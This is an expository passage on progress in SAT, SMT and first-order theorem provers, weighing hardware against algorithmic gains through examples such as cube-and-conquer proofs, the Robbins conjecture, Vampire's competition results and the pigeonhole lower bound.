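In the Time Leap Challenge, the old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old machine, and the new solvers solved an average of 191 on the new one, a gain of 138. Changing only the machine adds 27 problems, and changing only the solvers adds 41. The other 70, about half of the gain, appear only when both change. As with Stockfish, hardware's share of the gain therefore depends on the order of the upgrades. It is 20% if the machine is upgraded first and 70% if the solvers are. Without the doubtful Grasp results, the machine alone adds about 40 problems,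 the solvers alone add about 51, and about 58 still require both changes.

Memory is one reason, because a CDCL solver has to store what it learns, while a DPLL program needs little more than the problem and its current guesses. Kissat's 2020 version used about 500 megabytes on average for the 2022 problems it solved, and as much as 5.8 gigabytes for one of them. The 1999 computer had 1.5 gigabytes. Even in 2025, when the competition moved from machines with 128 gigabytes to machines with 30, several runs crashed while reading huge problems or checking long proofs.

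Memory size can't explain the solvers' gains in the Time Leap Challenge, which limited memory to 512 megabytes, but faster memory access probably explains some of them. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small store that it can read much faster than main memory. During propagation a solver jumps between clauses scattered through memory, and when they don't fit in the cache, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Fichte and colleagues chose their modern processor over a newer one partly for its much larger caches.

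Many of the algorithmic improvements save time by avoiding this wait for memory. Watched literals reduce the number of clauses the solver has to read. The solver siege also stores one statement from each clause alongside the watch list, so it can skip the clause if that statement is already true. Inprocessing does extra calculation to make the problem smaller, which is more worthwhile on modern processors because they can carry out many instructions in the time it takes to fetch data from memory.

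A solver designed for modern hardware can lose its advantage on an old machine. On the 2019 computer, MapleSAT solved 195 problems and a 2008 version of MiniSat solved 178. On the 1999 computer, MiniSat solved 84 and MapleSAT solved 77. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected MapleSAT's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its tuning for modern machines. This resembles the suggestion that chess programmers had been fitting their programs to bigger computers. CaDiCaL and Glucose still beat MiniSat on the old machine, so the pattern isn't general.

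Faster hardware also helped developers find better algorithms. Nobody can prove in advance that a new way of choosing variables or deleting clauses will help, so developers test it on problems from past competitions. If a solver is given 5,000 seconds for each of 400 problems and fails on half of them, the failures alone take about 12 days on one processor core of the type used in the SAT Museum. At the clock speed of the Pentium III in the Time Leap Challenge, the same test would take more than seven weeks.

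## Very large SAT runs and SMT solvers

Some mathematical problems would take even a modern SAT solver years on a single processor core. Researchers have solved several of them by dividing the work among hundreds or thousands of cores. Clause learning makes the work hard to divide because each learned clause may depend on earlier ones.

### Cube-and-conquer

Cube-and-conquer, which Marijn Heule and three colleagues published in 2012, uses a look-ahead solver to split the problem before clause learning starts. The solver sets a variable to true, works out what follows by unit propagation and scores how much simpler the problem has become. It does the same with the variable set to false, then multiplies the two scores. A variable that scores 10 both ways gets 100, while one that scores 19 and 1 gets only 19, so splits that make both halves easier rank higher. The solver branches on the variable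 with the highest product and splits each half in the same way until the remaining pieces look easy.

A piece's cube is the set of choices that lead to it. Splitting on a, and then on b where a is false, gives three cubes: "a", "not a and b", and "not a and not b". These cover every possibility, so if none of the pieces has a solution, neither does the original problem. Clause-learning solvers can work on the pieces without exchanging information.

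Splitting can save time even on one core. A look-ahead solver spends a lot of time on each choice, which is worthwhile near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects everything below it. A clause-learning solver makes choices quickly and does better once a short proof can be found.

### Four results in mathematics

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their run took about two days on 800 cores. On five sample pieces of the problem, clause learning alone took between 1.1 and six times as long as cube-and-conquer.

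Some of the saving came from work before the run. A number that appears in only one triple can always go in a group that splits the triple, so the researchers could drop that triple. Repeating this cut the number of variables from 6,494 to 3,745. They also adjusted the look-ahead scoring by hand, which reduced the estimated time from 300,000 core-hours to 35,000.

A person can follow one part of the result. Every solution for the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 fits in neither group. But showing that these four numbers must be grouped this way took a computer search.

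In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) found the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c. With two colours the answer is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours the answer is 160. Any five-colouring has 120 versions that differ only in how the colours are swapped, and Heule added clauses to rule out the duplicates. Even then, the search would have needed many decades of processor time with the usual look-ahead scoring, so he designed a new scoring method.

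Keller conjectured in 1930 that equal cubes filling space without gaps always include two that share a whole face. By 2002, mathematicians had proved this for up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight or more. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019) proved it for seven in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*. Andrzej Kisielewicz had already reduced the question to whether a certain network of 279,936 points contains 128 that are all connected to one another. A general tool for removing symmetric cases cut the computing time to a few years on one core, and the researchers' own symmetry arguments, some adapted from a 1940 proof for lower dimensions, cut it to 43 hours.

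Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. Overmars had already found 29 points without such a hexagon. Their first encoding of the problem checked 20 triangles for every six points. Heule and Scheucher noticed that the solver was deleting some of these checks as unnecessary, and worked out that checking one well-chosen triangle is enough. On a sample piece of the problem, this cut the time from 243 seconds to 39. The time for the whole problem fell by a factor of about 500, and most of the rest of the speedup probably came from splitting the problem by hand.

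The next table gives times in CPU years, where one CPU year is one core running for a year. The times before tuning are the researchers' rough estimates.

| Result | Before tuning | Final run | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples (2016) | 34 CPU years | 4 CPU years | almost 200 terabytes |
| Schur number five (2017) | many decades | 14 CPU years | 2,180 terabytes, compressed |
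| Keller's conjecture (2019) | a few CPU years | 43 hours | 224 gigabytes for the largest of three networks |
| Empty hexagon (2024) | 1,000 CPU years | 2 CPU years | 180 terabytes |

The proof sizes aren't directly comparable because the proofs are in different formats. Compared with the Pythagorean proof in the same format, the Schur proof is about ten times as large and the hexagon proof is about a third as large.

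For the empty hexagon, using a thousand machines shortened the wait by a factor of about 1,000, and human ingenuity reduced the work by a factor of about 500. For Keller's conjecture, ingenuity reduced the work by a factor of several hundred. These results support Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that knowledge can do what hardware can't, although in each case the knowledge shortened a generic search rather than replacing it. *From the Finite to the Infinite*, a 2025 paper on another combinatorial conjecture, reports that general-purpose splitting tools worked well, so splitting by hand is not always necessary.

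### Checking proofs that no person can read

A solver's claim that no solution exists is harder to check than a solution. Solvers can contain bugs, as the wrong answers from Grasp and zChaff showed. Modern solvers therefore record a proof, which is essentially the list of clauses they learned. Take the earlier example of a problem with no solution, which had five clauses:

1. a, or b
2. not a, or c
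3. not b, or not c
4. not a, or b
5. a, or c

A complete proof has two lines. The first is the clause "not a". To check it, suppose a is true. Clause 2 makes c true and clause 4 makes b true, which violates clause 3. The second line is the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. Since a is now false, clause 1 makes b true and clause 5 makes c true, which violates clause 3 again.

The checker only has to follow consequences like these, not search, so it can be far simpler than the solver. Researchers have also used theorem provers to show that some checkers are correct. A mathematician then doesn't have to trust the solver, the cluster or the look-ahead scoring. No one could check these results by reading them. Heule's solvers learned 11 trillion clauses for the Schur problem, which would take about 350,000 years to read at one clause a second.

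Checking used to take much longer than solving. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that regenerating the Pythagorean proof from its cubes took 508 CPU days, while converting and checking it took 3,479, nearly seven times as long. For the Schur problem, converting and checking took 36 CPU years, a little over three times as long as the clause-learning phase. By 2024, Heule and Scheucher could pass the proof straight to a checker on another core, which checked it as fast as the solver produced it, so they didn't need to store all 180 terabytes. For *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), each proof was similarly deleted after it was checked, and only a short digital fingerprint was published.

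A correct SAT proof doesn't settle the mathematical problem if the clauses don't match it. For the Pythagorean triples, the program that wrote the clauses was only 19 lines long, so people could check it by reading. The geometry and symmetry arguments behind the other results are harder to check. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) verifies them for the hexagon result in Lean, a theorem prover. Projects like this still took the SAT solver's answer as an assumption after an outside checker had approved it. *Biplanar graphs with independence number two are 9-colorable* (2026) removes that assumption for a different theorem by checking all 3,275 SAT proofs inside Lean.

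### How much more processors help

Cube-and-conquer speeds up almost linearly, so doubling the number of cores nearly halves the time. The Pythagorean run needed about 35,000 core-hours, which is 44 hours on each of 800 cores, and it finished in about two days.

This works only if the pieces are small enough, because the run can't finish before its hardest piece does, however many cores are available. Heule and Scheucher tested different numbers of cubes on a smaller geometry problem that would take an estimated 1,000 core-hours without splitting. The last column below shows the total time divided by the time for the hardest piece, which is the largest possible speed-up from running the pieces in parallel.

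| Cubes | Total core-hours | Hardest piece | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 521 | 29 hours | 18 |
| 629 | 323 | 3.3 hours | 98 |
| 7,393 | 231 | 16 minutes | 877 |
| 89,384 | 338 | 2.1 minutes | 9,800 |
| 312,418 | 607 | 1.1 minutes | 32,700 |

Splitting the problem into 7,393 cubes cut the total work to less than a quarter of what it would have been without splitting. More cubes allowed the run to use more cores, but the total work rose again. An automatic tool that had worked for the Schur problem produced a split that would have taken about 10,000 core-hours, ten times as long as not splitting.

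Parallel portfolio solvers run many solvers with different settings on the same problem, instead of dividing it, and the solvers exchange useful learned clauses. Balyo, Sanders and Sinz built HordeSat this way and tested it on up to 2,048 cores. According to *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018), its average speed-up was sometimes better than linear, but the median was below linear. A few lucky runs can produce this pattern. If four problems run 500 times faster and a fifth runs 50,000 times faster, the average speed-up is 10,400 but the median is only 500. The median is a better guide to the speed-up on a typical problem.

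The shortfall arises partly because the solvers repeat much of one another's work unless they share clauses, which is hard to do well. Mallob, a newer system of the same kind that can run on up to 2,560 cores, solved 59 of 80 test problems when it shared very few clauses and 64 with the most generous setting (*Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud*, 2022). Memory also limits scaling. Asín, Olate and Ferres found in *Cache Performance Study of Portfolio-Based Parallel CDCL SAT Solvers* (2013) that competition for the processor's cache was a main cause of poor scaling, so extra cores on one chip add less than the same number of separate machines. *HordeSat* (2015) also names memory use as a possible obstacle beyond 1,024 cores, since each solver may need its own copy of a large problem.

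Some proofs are also inherently sequential. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a thousand cores can't produce the steps at the same time. Research described in the 2018 review concluded that solvers can't produce such proofs with a high degree of parallelism, however well they share clauses.

### How SMT solvers work

Many practical questions involve numbers or computer memory as well as true-or-false variables. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends SAT to these questions. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with theory solvers, which are procedures for subjects such as arithmetic, arrays or bit-vectors (binary numbers of fixed length, like those in a processor). The SAT solver assigns true or false to the conditions, and the theory solvers check whether those assignments are consistent with the rules of their subjects.

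Suppose x and y are whole numbers that must meet four conditions:

- x ≥ 5, or y ≥ 5
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 1
- y ≥ 2

The solver treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and proceeds as follows.

1. The SAT solver makes the last three conditions true, as they must be. For the first condition, it makes "x ≥ 5" true and "y ≥ 5" false.
2. The arithmetic solver refutes this. If x is at least 5 and y is at least 2, their sum is at least 7, not 6 or less. It returns a new clause, which says that "x ≥ 5", "y ≥ 2" and "x + y ≤ 6" can't all be true.
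3. The SAT solver adds the clause. Since the other two comparisons must be true, "x ≥ 5" has to be false, and the first condition then makes "y ≥ 5" true.
4. The arithmetic solver accepts this proposal and finds x = 1, y = 5.

If the third condition had been x ≥ 2, the arithmetic solver would have refuted the second proposal too, and the SAT solver would have proved that no solution exists. The new clauses work like the ones a SAT solver learns from its own conflicts.

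For bit-vectors, solvers often translate the arithmetic into SAT clauses instead. The SAT solver then does most of the solving, so better SAT solvers directly improve SMT solving. SMT solvers also have an annual competition, SMT-COMP, first held in 2005. *SMT-COMP 2022* (Barbosa, Hoenicke and Bobot, 2022) includes proof checking among the competition's goals.

### A billion queries a day

The largest known industrial use of SAT and SMT solvers is at Amazon. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that the company runs them more than a billion times a day, or about 12,000 times a second. Many of these queries come from Zelkova, which checks who has access to customers' data. For example, a customer might want to know whether anyone can open a file without logging in. Zelkova translates the question and the customer's access rules into an SMT query and sends it to several solvers,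 according to the conference abstract *Zelkova*.

In five years, Zelkova's use grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion. More hardware can support this kind of growth almost without limit because the queries are independent. The increase shows that SMT solvers are useful and fast on small questions, but not that they can answer questions a million times harder. Whalen distinguishes these real-time queries from large queries about software and hardware, which are at the limit of what current solvers can do.

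### Where more compute stops helping

Conditions that begin "for every x" are among the hardest for a solver to handle. It can't try every number, so it chooses particular values that seem relevant. Suppose one condition is that f(x) is less than f(x + 1) for every x, and f(0) appears in the problem. Setting x = 0 introduces f(1), setting x = 1 introduces f(2), and the solver can continue like this forever. A faster computer only produces useless facts more quickly. The solver has to choose the few values that matter, often with the help of hints that people write by hand.

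Multiplying variables together is also hard. No algorithm can decide every problem about whole numbers that involves both addition and multiplication. A finite search can always decide problems about bit-vectors, but multiplication makes their translation into SAT large. The ordinary school method for multiplying two 64-bit numbers needs 4,096 one-bit products, and each becomes part of the SAT problem.

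An SMT solver may fail on a problem it could previously solve after a change that doesn't affect the problem's meaning. Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel (2024), in *Towards Performance Interfaces for SMT Solvers*, describe queries that look easy but run out of time after someone reorders the conditions or renames a variable. Such changes can affect which choices the solver makes first. A programmer who uses an SMT solver to prove that software is correct may therefore find that an old proof no longer works after a harmless edit. More time helps if the new search is only a little longer, but not if the solver keeps deriving useless facts without end.

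*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) lists Microsoft and Amazon projects among those affected by solver instability. It also describes several tools for dealing with it. Mariposa measures how often it happens, Shake removes conditions irrelevant to the query, and Cazamariposas identifies likely causes and suggests repairs.

The rate of instability varies by project and tool. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) gives Mariposa results for projects in Verus, a system for proving programs correct. In one project, all 363 queries were stable. In the original version of a larger one, 1,458 of 1,472 were stable, five were unstable and nine had no successful run. Giving the solver more background facts slightly increased instability in most of the projects. Verus is more stable than most similar tools, so instability is probably more common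 elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about whether instability is unavoidable. If a solver could first rewrite all equivalent queries into one standard form, irrelevant changes would have no effect, but finding that form may be as hard as answering the query. Some suspect that ordinary engineering faults cause many of the failures and that developers could fix them one by one.

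## Saturation theorem provers

SMT solvers often do poorly on conditions that begin "for every x", and much of mathematics consists of such statements. The standard language for writing them is first-order logic, which can express "for every x" and "there is an x", along with properties, relations and functions. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can always decide whether one first-order statement follows from others. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the statement does follow, but otherwise it may go on forever, because each new fact can lead to another, as when an SMT solver keeps finding new values to substitute for x.

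To prove a statement, a saturation theorem prover adds the statement's negation to the axioms, converts everything into clauses and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. If it runs out of new consequences first, the statement doesn't follow from the axioms. *Interactive Visualization of Saturation Attempts in Vampire* (2020) calls this the leading approach in first-order logic and names Vampire and E as the state of the art.

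### Resolution and superposition

Resolution derives a new clause from two old ones. In these two clauses, x and y can stand for anyone:

- not parent(x, y), or ancestor(x, y)
- parent(Ann, Bob)

The program compares the two statements about parents and finds that they match if x is Ann and y is Bob, a step called unification. The second clause then rules out the first option in the first clause, which leaves ancestor(Ann, Bob). If that was the statement to prove, the program began by assuming "not ancestor(Ann, Bob)", so it now has a contradiction. A SAT solver has no variables that stand for people, so for 1,000 people it would need a million copies of the first clause, one for each choice of x and y.

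Equations need another rule, superposition, because one side of an equation can replace the other anywhere inside a longer expression. Suppose the program has the equations (x + y) − y = x and a + b = c. Substituting a for x and b for y turns the first equation into (a + b) − b = a. Superposition then replaces a + b with c to derive c − b = a. It replaces only the larger side of an equation with the smaller, under a fixed ordering of expressions. Without that restriction, the equation x + 0 = x would let the program turn a into a + 0, then (a + 0) + 0, and so on.

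Provers also delete redundant clauses. Once a prover has "mortal(x)", which says that everyone is mortal, it can delete "mortal(Ann), or rich(Ann)". It can also use x + 0 = x to shorten other clauses and delete the longer versions.

### The given-clause loop

Most saturation provers keep two sets of clauses: processed clauses, which they have already combined with one another, and waiting clauses. They repeat these steps:

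1. Pick a waiting clause, called the given clause.
2. Simplify it using the processed clauses, and discard it if it is redundant.
3. Combine it with every processed clause by resolution or superposition.
4. Simplify the conclusions, discard the redundant ones and add the rest to the waiting set. Stop if one of them is a contradiction.
5. Move the given clause to the processed set.

The waiting set soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose that each pair of processed clauses produces one conclusion that survives step 4.

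| Clauses processed | Conclusions stored | Processed clauses as a share of those stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 0.02% |

If the running time is proportional to the number of pairs, ten times the compute lets the program process only about 3.2 times as many clauses (the square root of ten). Choosing clauses better in step 1 can help far more than adding compute. If a proof needs a clause that the program picks 50,000th, the program must first try about 1.25 billion pairs. If it picks that clause 500th, it tries about 125,000, which is 10,000 times fewer.

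A prover can check a finished proof quickly, but it has no reliable test for whether a waiting clause will be part of one. It usually chooses the next clause by a ratio between weight and age. For example, it might pick the lightest clause (roughly, the shortest) five times, then the oldest clause once. Short clauses take little computation to process and are closer to a contradiction, and picking old ones prevents any clause from waiting forever.

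The waiting set also fills memory. Twee, a current prover that handles only equations, stores just enough about each waiting conclusion to rebuild it later, according to the developer description in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026). At 12 bytes each, the 50 million conclusions in the table would take 600 megabytes, and Twee can run for an hour or more without running out of memory.

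### The Robbins conjecture

In October 1996 a saturation prover settled a question that had been open since the 1930s. Boolean algebra describes the behaviour of "or", written +, and "not", written n. In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington published three equations from which all of it follows. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

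n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Neither Robbins nor Huntington could prove that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem too. McCune (1996) reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that his program EQP found a proof in about eight days on one RS/6000 processor, using about 30 megabytes of memory.

EQP built on a result from the early 1980s, when Steve Winker showed that Robbins's equations give Boolean algebra if some elements C and D satisfy n(C + D) = n(C). EQP therefore only had to prove that such a pair exists, which it did by assuming that n(x + y) never equals n(x) and deriving a contradiction. Winker had worked by hand, with insight from earlier prover searches. Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, also stresses that McCune's proof relied on conditions already known to be sufficient.

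McCune also had to choose the settings. The successful search discarded every equation with a weight above 70. It selected pairs of equations to combine, instead of single ones, and restricted which matches counted. His account on the web lists the settings that worked but not the ones that failed, so the eight-day figure may not include a good deal of the computing he did.

EQP's treatment of sums probably saved more work than a faster processor would have. A sum of five different terms can be written in 1,680 ways, counting every order and grouping, and EQP treated them all as the same expression. Computing power also mattered, but less than one might expect from the fame of the result. If processors doubled in speed every two years, the same search would have taken about eight months on a 1986 machine, which is long but feasible.

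The proof was still a success for generic search, since EQP was given no special information about Robbins algebras beyond Winker's condition. A companion page by McCune, in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, shows that even this condition was unnecessary, by giving a direct proof of Huntington's equation from another EQP search. EQP couldn't yet write its proofs in a form that a simple program could check, so McCune used its proof to guide an older prover, Otter, which could.

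### Twenty-two million implications

The largest recent test of provers in algebra is the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024. It concerns magmas, which are sets with one operation, written ◇, that need not obey any rules. There are 4,694 equations that use ◇ at most four times, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project's goal was to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different equations, whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. No program can answer all questions of this kind, and even short equations can be hard. One equation that uses ◇ four times forces all elements of a magma to be equal, but the only known proofs of this came from computer searches until the project's members turned one into a proof that people can read.

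Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that the project answered every question by April 2025 and checked the answers in Lean. About 37% of the implications were true. Because implications form chains, only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automated provers could produce a complete set of these proofs very quickly. Small multiplication tables refuted many of the false implications, but people had to devise delicate constructions for about two dozen. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

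*Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) tested how much one prover could do alone. Vampire tried to resolve every pair without using chains. It alternated between saturation and a search for finite counterexamples, which sometimes shows instead that no counterexample exists. Each row of the table covers the pairs still unsolved after the rows above it.

| Method and limit per pair | Proved | Refuted |
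|---|---|---|
| Counterexample search, 500 million instructions | 275,209 | 13,837,151 |
| Saturation, 500 million instructions | 7,895,986 | 778 |
| Counterexample search, 60 seconds | 0 | 16,302 |
| Saturation, 600 seconds | 2,390 | 36 |
| Counterexample search, 600 seconds | 0 | 28 |

Vampire settled 99.995% of the pairs and left 1,062 unsettled. It proved all 8,173,585 true implications, so the unsettled pairs were all false implications. Runs lasting a fraction of a second proved all but 2,390 of the true implications, and saturation runs with more than a thousand times as much time proved the rest.

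More compute helped much less with the last refutations. The final counterexample search had ten times as long as the previous one and solved only 28 of the 1,090 remaining pairs. This is partly because 820 or 822 of the false implications hold in every finite magma, so no search for finite counterexamples can refute them. At least 240 of the unsolved pairs do have finite counterexamples, but Vampire didn't find them in ten minutes.

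An online discussion among Reinke, Janota and Tao (2025) gives a slightly lower count of failures, 1,030. It also mentions a drawback of refuting an implication by saturation: the result can't immediately be turned into a Lean proof. Proofs that an implication holds are easier to convert. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) used the project's tools to convert Vampire proofs to Lean for equations combined with the associative law.

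Vampire's proofs can be hard to understand even when they are correct. Tao challenged others to find a readable alternative to a 62-step Vampire proof that equation 650 implies equation 448. Twee's proof took 137 steps. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that breaks a proof into smaller results, proves each with both Vampire and Twee, and combines the outputs. The tool found a 20-step proof of the implication and cut another Vampire proof from 151 steps to 10.

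### What made Vampire and E stronger

Better indexing made each step of the loop faster. A prover with a million clauses can't try simplifying each new expression with every equation. It stores the equations in a tree that branches on their symbols in order, as a dictionary groups words by their first letters, and follows only the branches that could match. E also stores each distinct expression only once, so when it simplifies one, the result is available everywhere the expression occurs. Like a faster processor, indexing speeds up the search without improving the choice of clauses.

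Vampire's AVATAR system changes the search itself by passing some of the work to a SAT solver. For example, the clause "tall(x), or quiet(y)" means that either everyone is tall or everyone is quiet, because x and y are different variables. Without AVATAR, every conclusion Vampire drew from "tall(x)" would also include "or quiet(y)", and a conclusion from ten such clauses could have ten extra parts.

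AVATAR gives "tall(x)" and "quiet(y)" a label each and adds a constraint to the SAT solver that at least one label is true. If the solver makes the first label true, Vampire works with the short clause "tall(x)" and records that it depends on that label. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver has to make the second label true instead. If that also leads to a contradiction, the proof is complete. This resembles an SMT solver, with first-order reasoning in place of arithmetic. *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)* (2026) credits AVATAR with contributing to Vampire's success, and *Case Study* (2025) says it greatly improves efficiency in many cases. *The Vampire Diary*, a 2025 paper by the program's developers, lists it among Vampire's major developments.

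Another change was to replace one long search with a schedule of many short ones, each using a different strategy. A strategy is a set of rules for tasks such as choosing clauses and ordering expressions. According to the entry for E in Sutcliffe's collection, its developer tested about 1,615 strategies and kept 420. For each class of problems, the schedule starts with the strategy that solves the most, then repeatedly adds the one that solves the most remaining problems. Suppose strategy A solves 60 of 100 test problems, B solves 55 and C solves 30. If A already solves 50 of B's problems but only 10 of C's, the schedule runs A, then C, because C adds 20 problems and B adds only 5.

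A strategy's time slice can be a fraction of a second. TPTP, the problem library used for the field's annual competition, publishes logs of the runs. In one log, Vampire allows one strategy 634 million processor instructions and another 157 million. At one instruction per clock cycle on a 2.1-gigahertz machine, these take about 0.3 and 0.07 seconds. Developers also still add strategies by hand. E's entry for 2026 mentions a new one "hacked into it manually at the last moment".

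A schedule is a simple layer that chooses among methods, somewhat like a metalevel architecture. But it doesn't reason about the structure of a proof, as proof planning does, or write new methods. Developers choose its strategies mainly by running them on thousands of problems and counting how many they solve.

In the newest change, Vampire 5.0.1, from 2026, can use a neural network instead of weight and age to choose the given clause. Its developers trained several networks on the TPTP library and tested them on problems kept out of the training. The networks did worse on these problems than on the training problems, but better than the version without them. As in chess and Go, the time limit doesn't count the compute used in training.

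### Competition results

The annual competition, CASC, gives every program the same unseen problems on the same machines. In July 2026 each program had one eight-core processor, and a TPTP log (2026) shows Vampire using seven cores, with a limit of 180 seconds for a first-order problem. Vampire won every division, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). Much of Vampire's development takes place at that university. Sutcliffe (2016) notes in *Things you Can't do With a Vampire* that it had won the main first-order division at 14 competitions in a row.

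TPTP's detailed results from 2025 include McCune's later prover, Prover9, in a version unchanged since 2009. The last column below counts the problems each program solved without the benefit of a second core.

| Program | First-order problems solved (of 500) | Average time when solved | Solved using at most one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 455 | 6.6 seconds | 183 |
| iProver 3.9.3 | 367 | 28.6 seconds | 1 |
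| E 3.3.0 | 364 | 19.2 seconds | 107 |
| Prover9 (2009) | 119 | 32.3 seconds | 118 |

Vampire solved nearly four times as many problems as Prover9 on identical hardware. Extra cores can't explain the whole difference, since Vampire solved 183 problems on at most one core, more than Prover9's total. The comparison favours newer programs, though, because the organisers leave out problems that most current systems solve easily.

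Progress isn't steady from year to year. The previous version, Vampire 4.9, also ran in 2025 and solved 466 of the same 500 problems, 11 more than Vampire 5.0. On higher-order problems, which allow statements about functions and properties themselves, version 4.9 solved 463 in 2024, compared with 447 for version 4.8. In 2025 it solved 455, compared with 449 for version 5.0.

### One strategy or many

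Nobody appears to have published a study of theorem provers that separates the effect of faster hardware from that of better algorithms, as the Time Leap Challenge did for SAT. CASC compares programs on the same machines, and its problems change each year, so it can't show how much an unchanged prover gains from a faster computer.

Giving a single strategy more time usually seems to help only a little. Sutcliffe bases the competition's time limits partly on his observation that provers "solve most problems quickly and very few slowly". We would expect this pattern if the waiting set grows with the square of the number of processed clauses. But the few slow successes can be valuable. The Robbins proof took eight days, and in the magma experiment, longer runs proved every true implication that the short ones had missed.

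Spreading the same compute over many strategies looks more promising than giving it all to one, because a strategy that makes a bad choice early can waste almost any amount of time. A short attempt with different settings may avoid that choice. The strategies can also run on separate cores of a modern machine without exchanging clauses.

The closest thing to a direct test is a new version of Prover9 by Jeff Machado, an independent researcher. It keeps McCune's inference algorithms but runs up to 96 strategies across several cores, and a small decision tree chooses their order for each problem. It also selects relevant axioms when a problem has many. In Machado's own tests, it performed about a third better than the 2009 version. Axiom selection accounts for some of this improvement, so the gain from more strategies and cores is probably smaller.

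A gain of a third would raise the old Prover9's 2025 total from 119 problems to about 160, still far below Vampire's 455. This estimate is rough because Machado used different test problems, but it suggests that most of Vampire's lead comes from better inference methods and better-tuned strategies, not simply from running more searches at once.

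## Combinatorial explosion and heavy-tailed running times

Like theorem provers, SAT solvers solve most of their problems quickly and very few slowly. Developers show this by plotting the number of test problems a program solves against the time limit per problem. The curve usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

The main cause is combinatorial explosion, in which each choice a problem adds multiplies the number of possibilities. Two problems of similar size can differ in difficulty by a factor of a million. Suppose a test set has 50 problems that need between 1 and 10 seconds, another 50 that need between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100 million seconds, for a total of 400. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, a solver solves about 185 of them. Doubling the limit adds 15 more, and so does doubling it again. Solving all 400 would require a limit of about three years per problem.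 The number of problems solved grows with the logarithm of the compute, as does the depth of a game-tree search.

Published results show both flat and rising curves. In the magma experiment, Vampire's long saturation runs added only 0.03% to the implications that its short runs had proved, because no other true implications were left to prove. A flat curve can therefore mean that no problems remain, as well as that the remaining ones are much too hard. The SAT solver Glucose 3.0, by contrast, was still solving more problems near the end of its 5,000-second time limit. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) reports 61 problems from the 2020 SAT competition that Glucose solved only after half an hour.

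The curve also doesn't show how long the next problem will take. Gomes, Selman and Kautz warn in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* that that problem may need exponentially more time than any the solver has been given so far.

### The pigeonhole principle

If 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, at least two of them share a hole. Trying to give each pigeon its own hole can be written as a SAT problem with 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 550 forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. The problem is tiny by modern standards, and a person sees at once that it has no solution.

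Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), where n is the number of holes and δ is a fixed positive number. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound superpolynomial and credit later researchers with exponential ones. The two descriptions probably use different measures of size. The number of clauses grows roughly as n³, so a bound that is exponential in the number of holes is superpolynomial but less than exponential in the length of the problem.

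Haken's result applies to clause learning because a solver derives each learned clause by resolution. A run that shows a problem has no solution therefore produces a resolution proof, and can't be much shorter than that proof. This limit holds even for an idealised clause-learning solver that always makes the best choice. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (Li, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier proofs that such a solver is only about as powerful as resolution. If each extra hole doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more holes in the same time.

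Extended resolution, which lets a proof define new variables, avoids the limit. Haken noted that it gives proofs of these problems whose length grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

1. Assume that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes without sharing.
2. Remove the eleventh pigeon and close the tenth hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it to the one the eleventh pigeon has just left.
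3. Ten pigeons now fit into nine holes. Define new variables for this arrangement.
4. Repeat until two pigeons fit into one hole without sharing, which is a contradiction.

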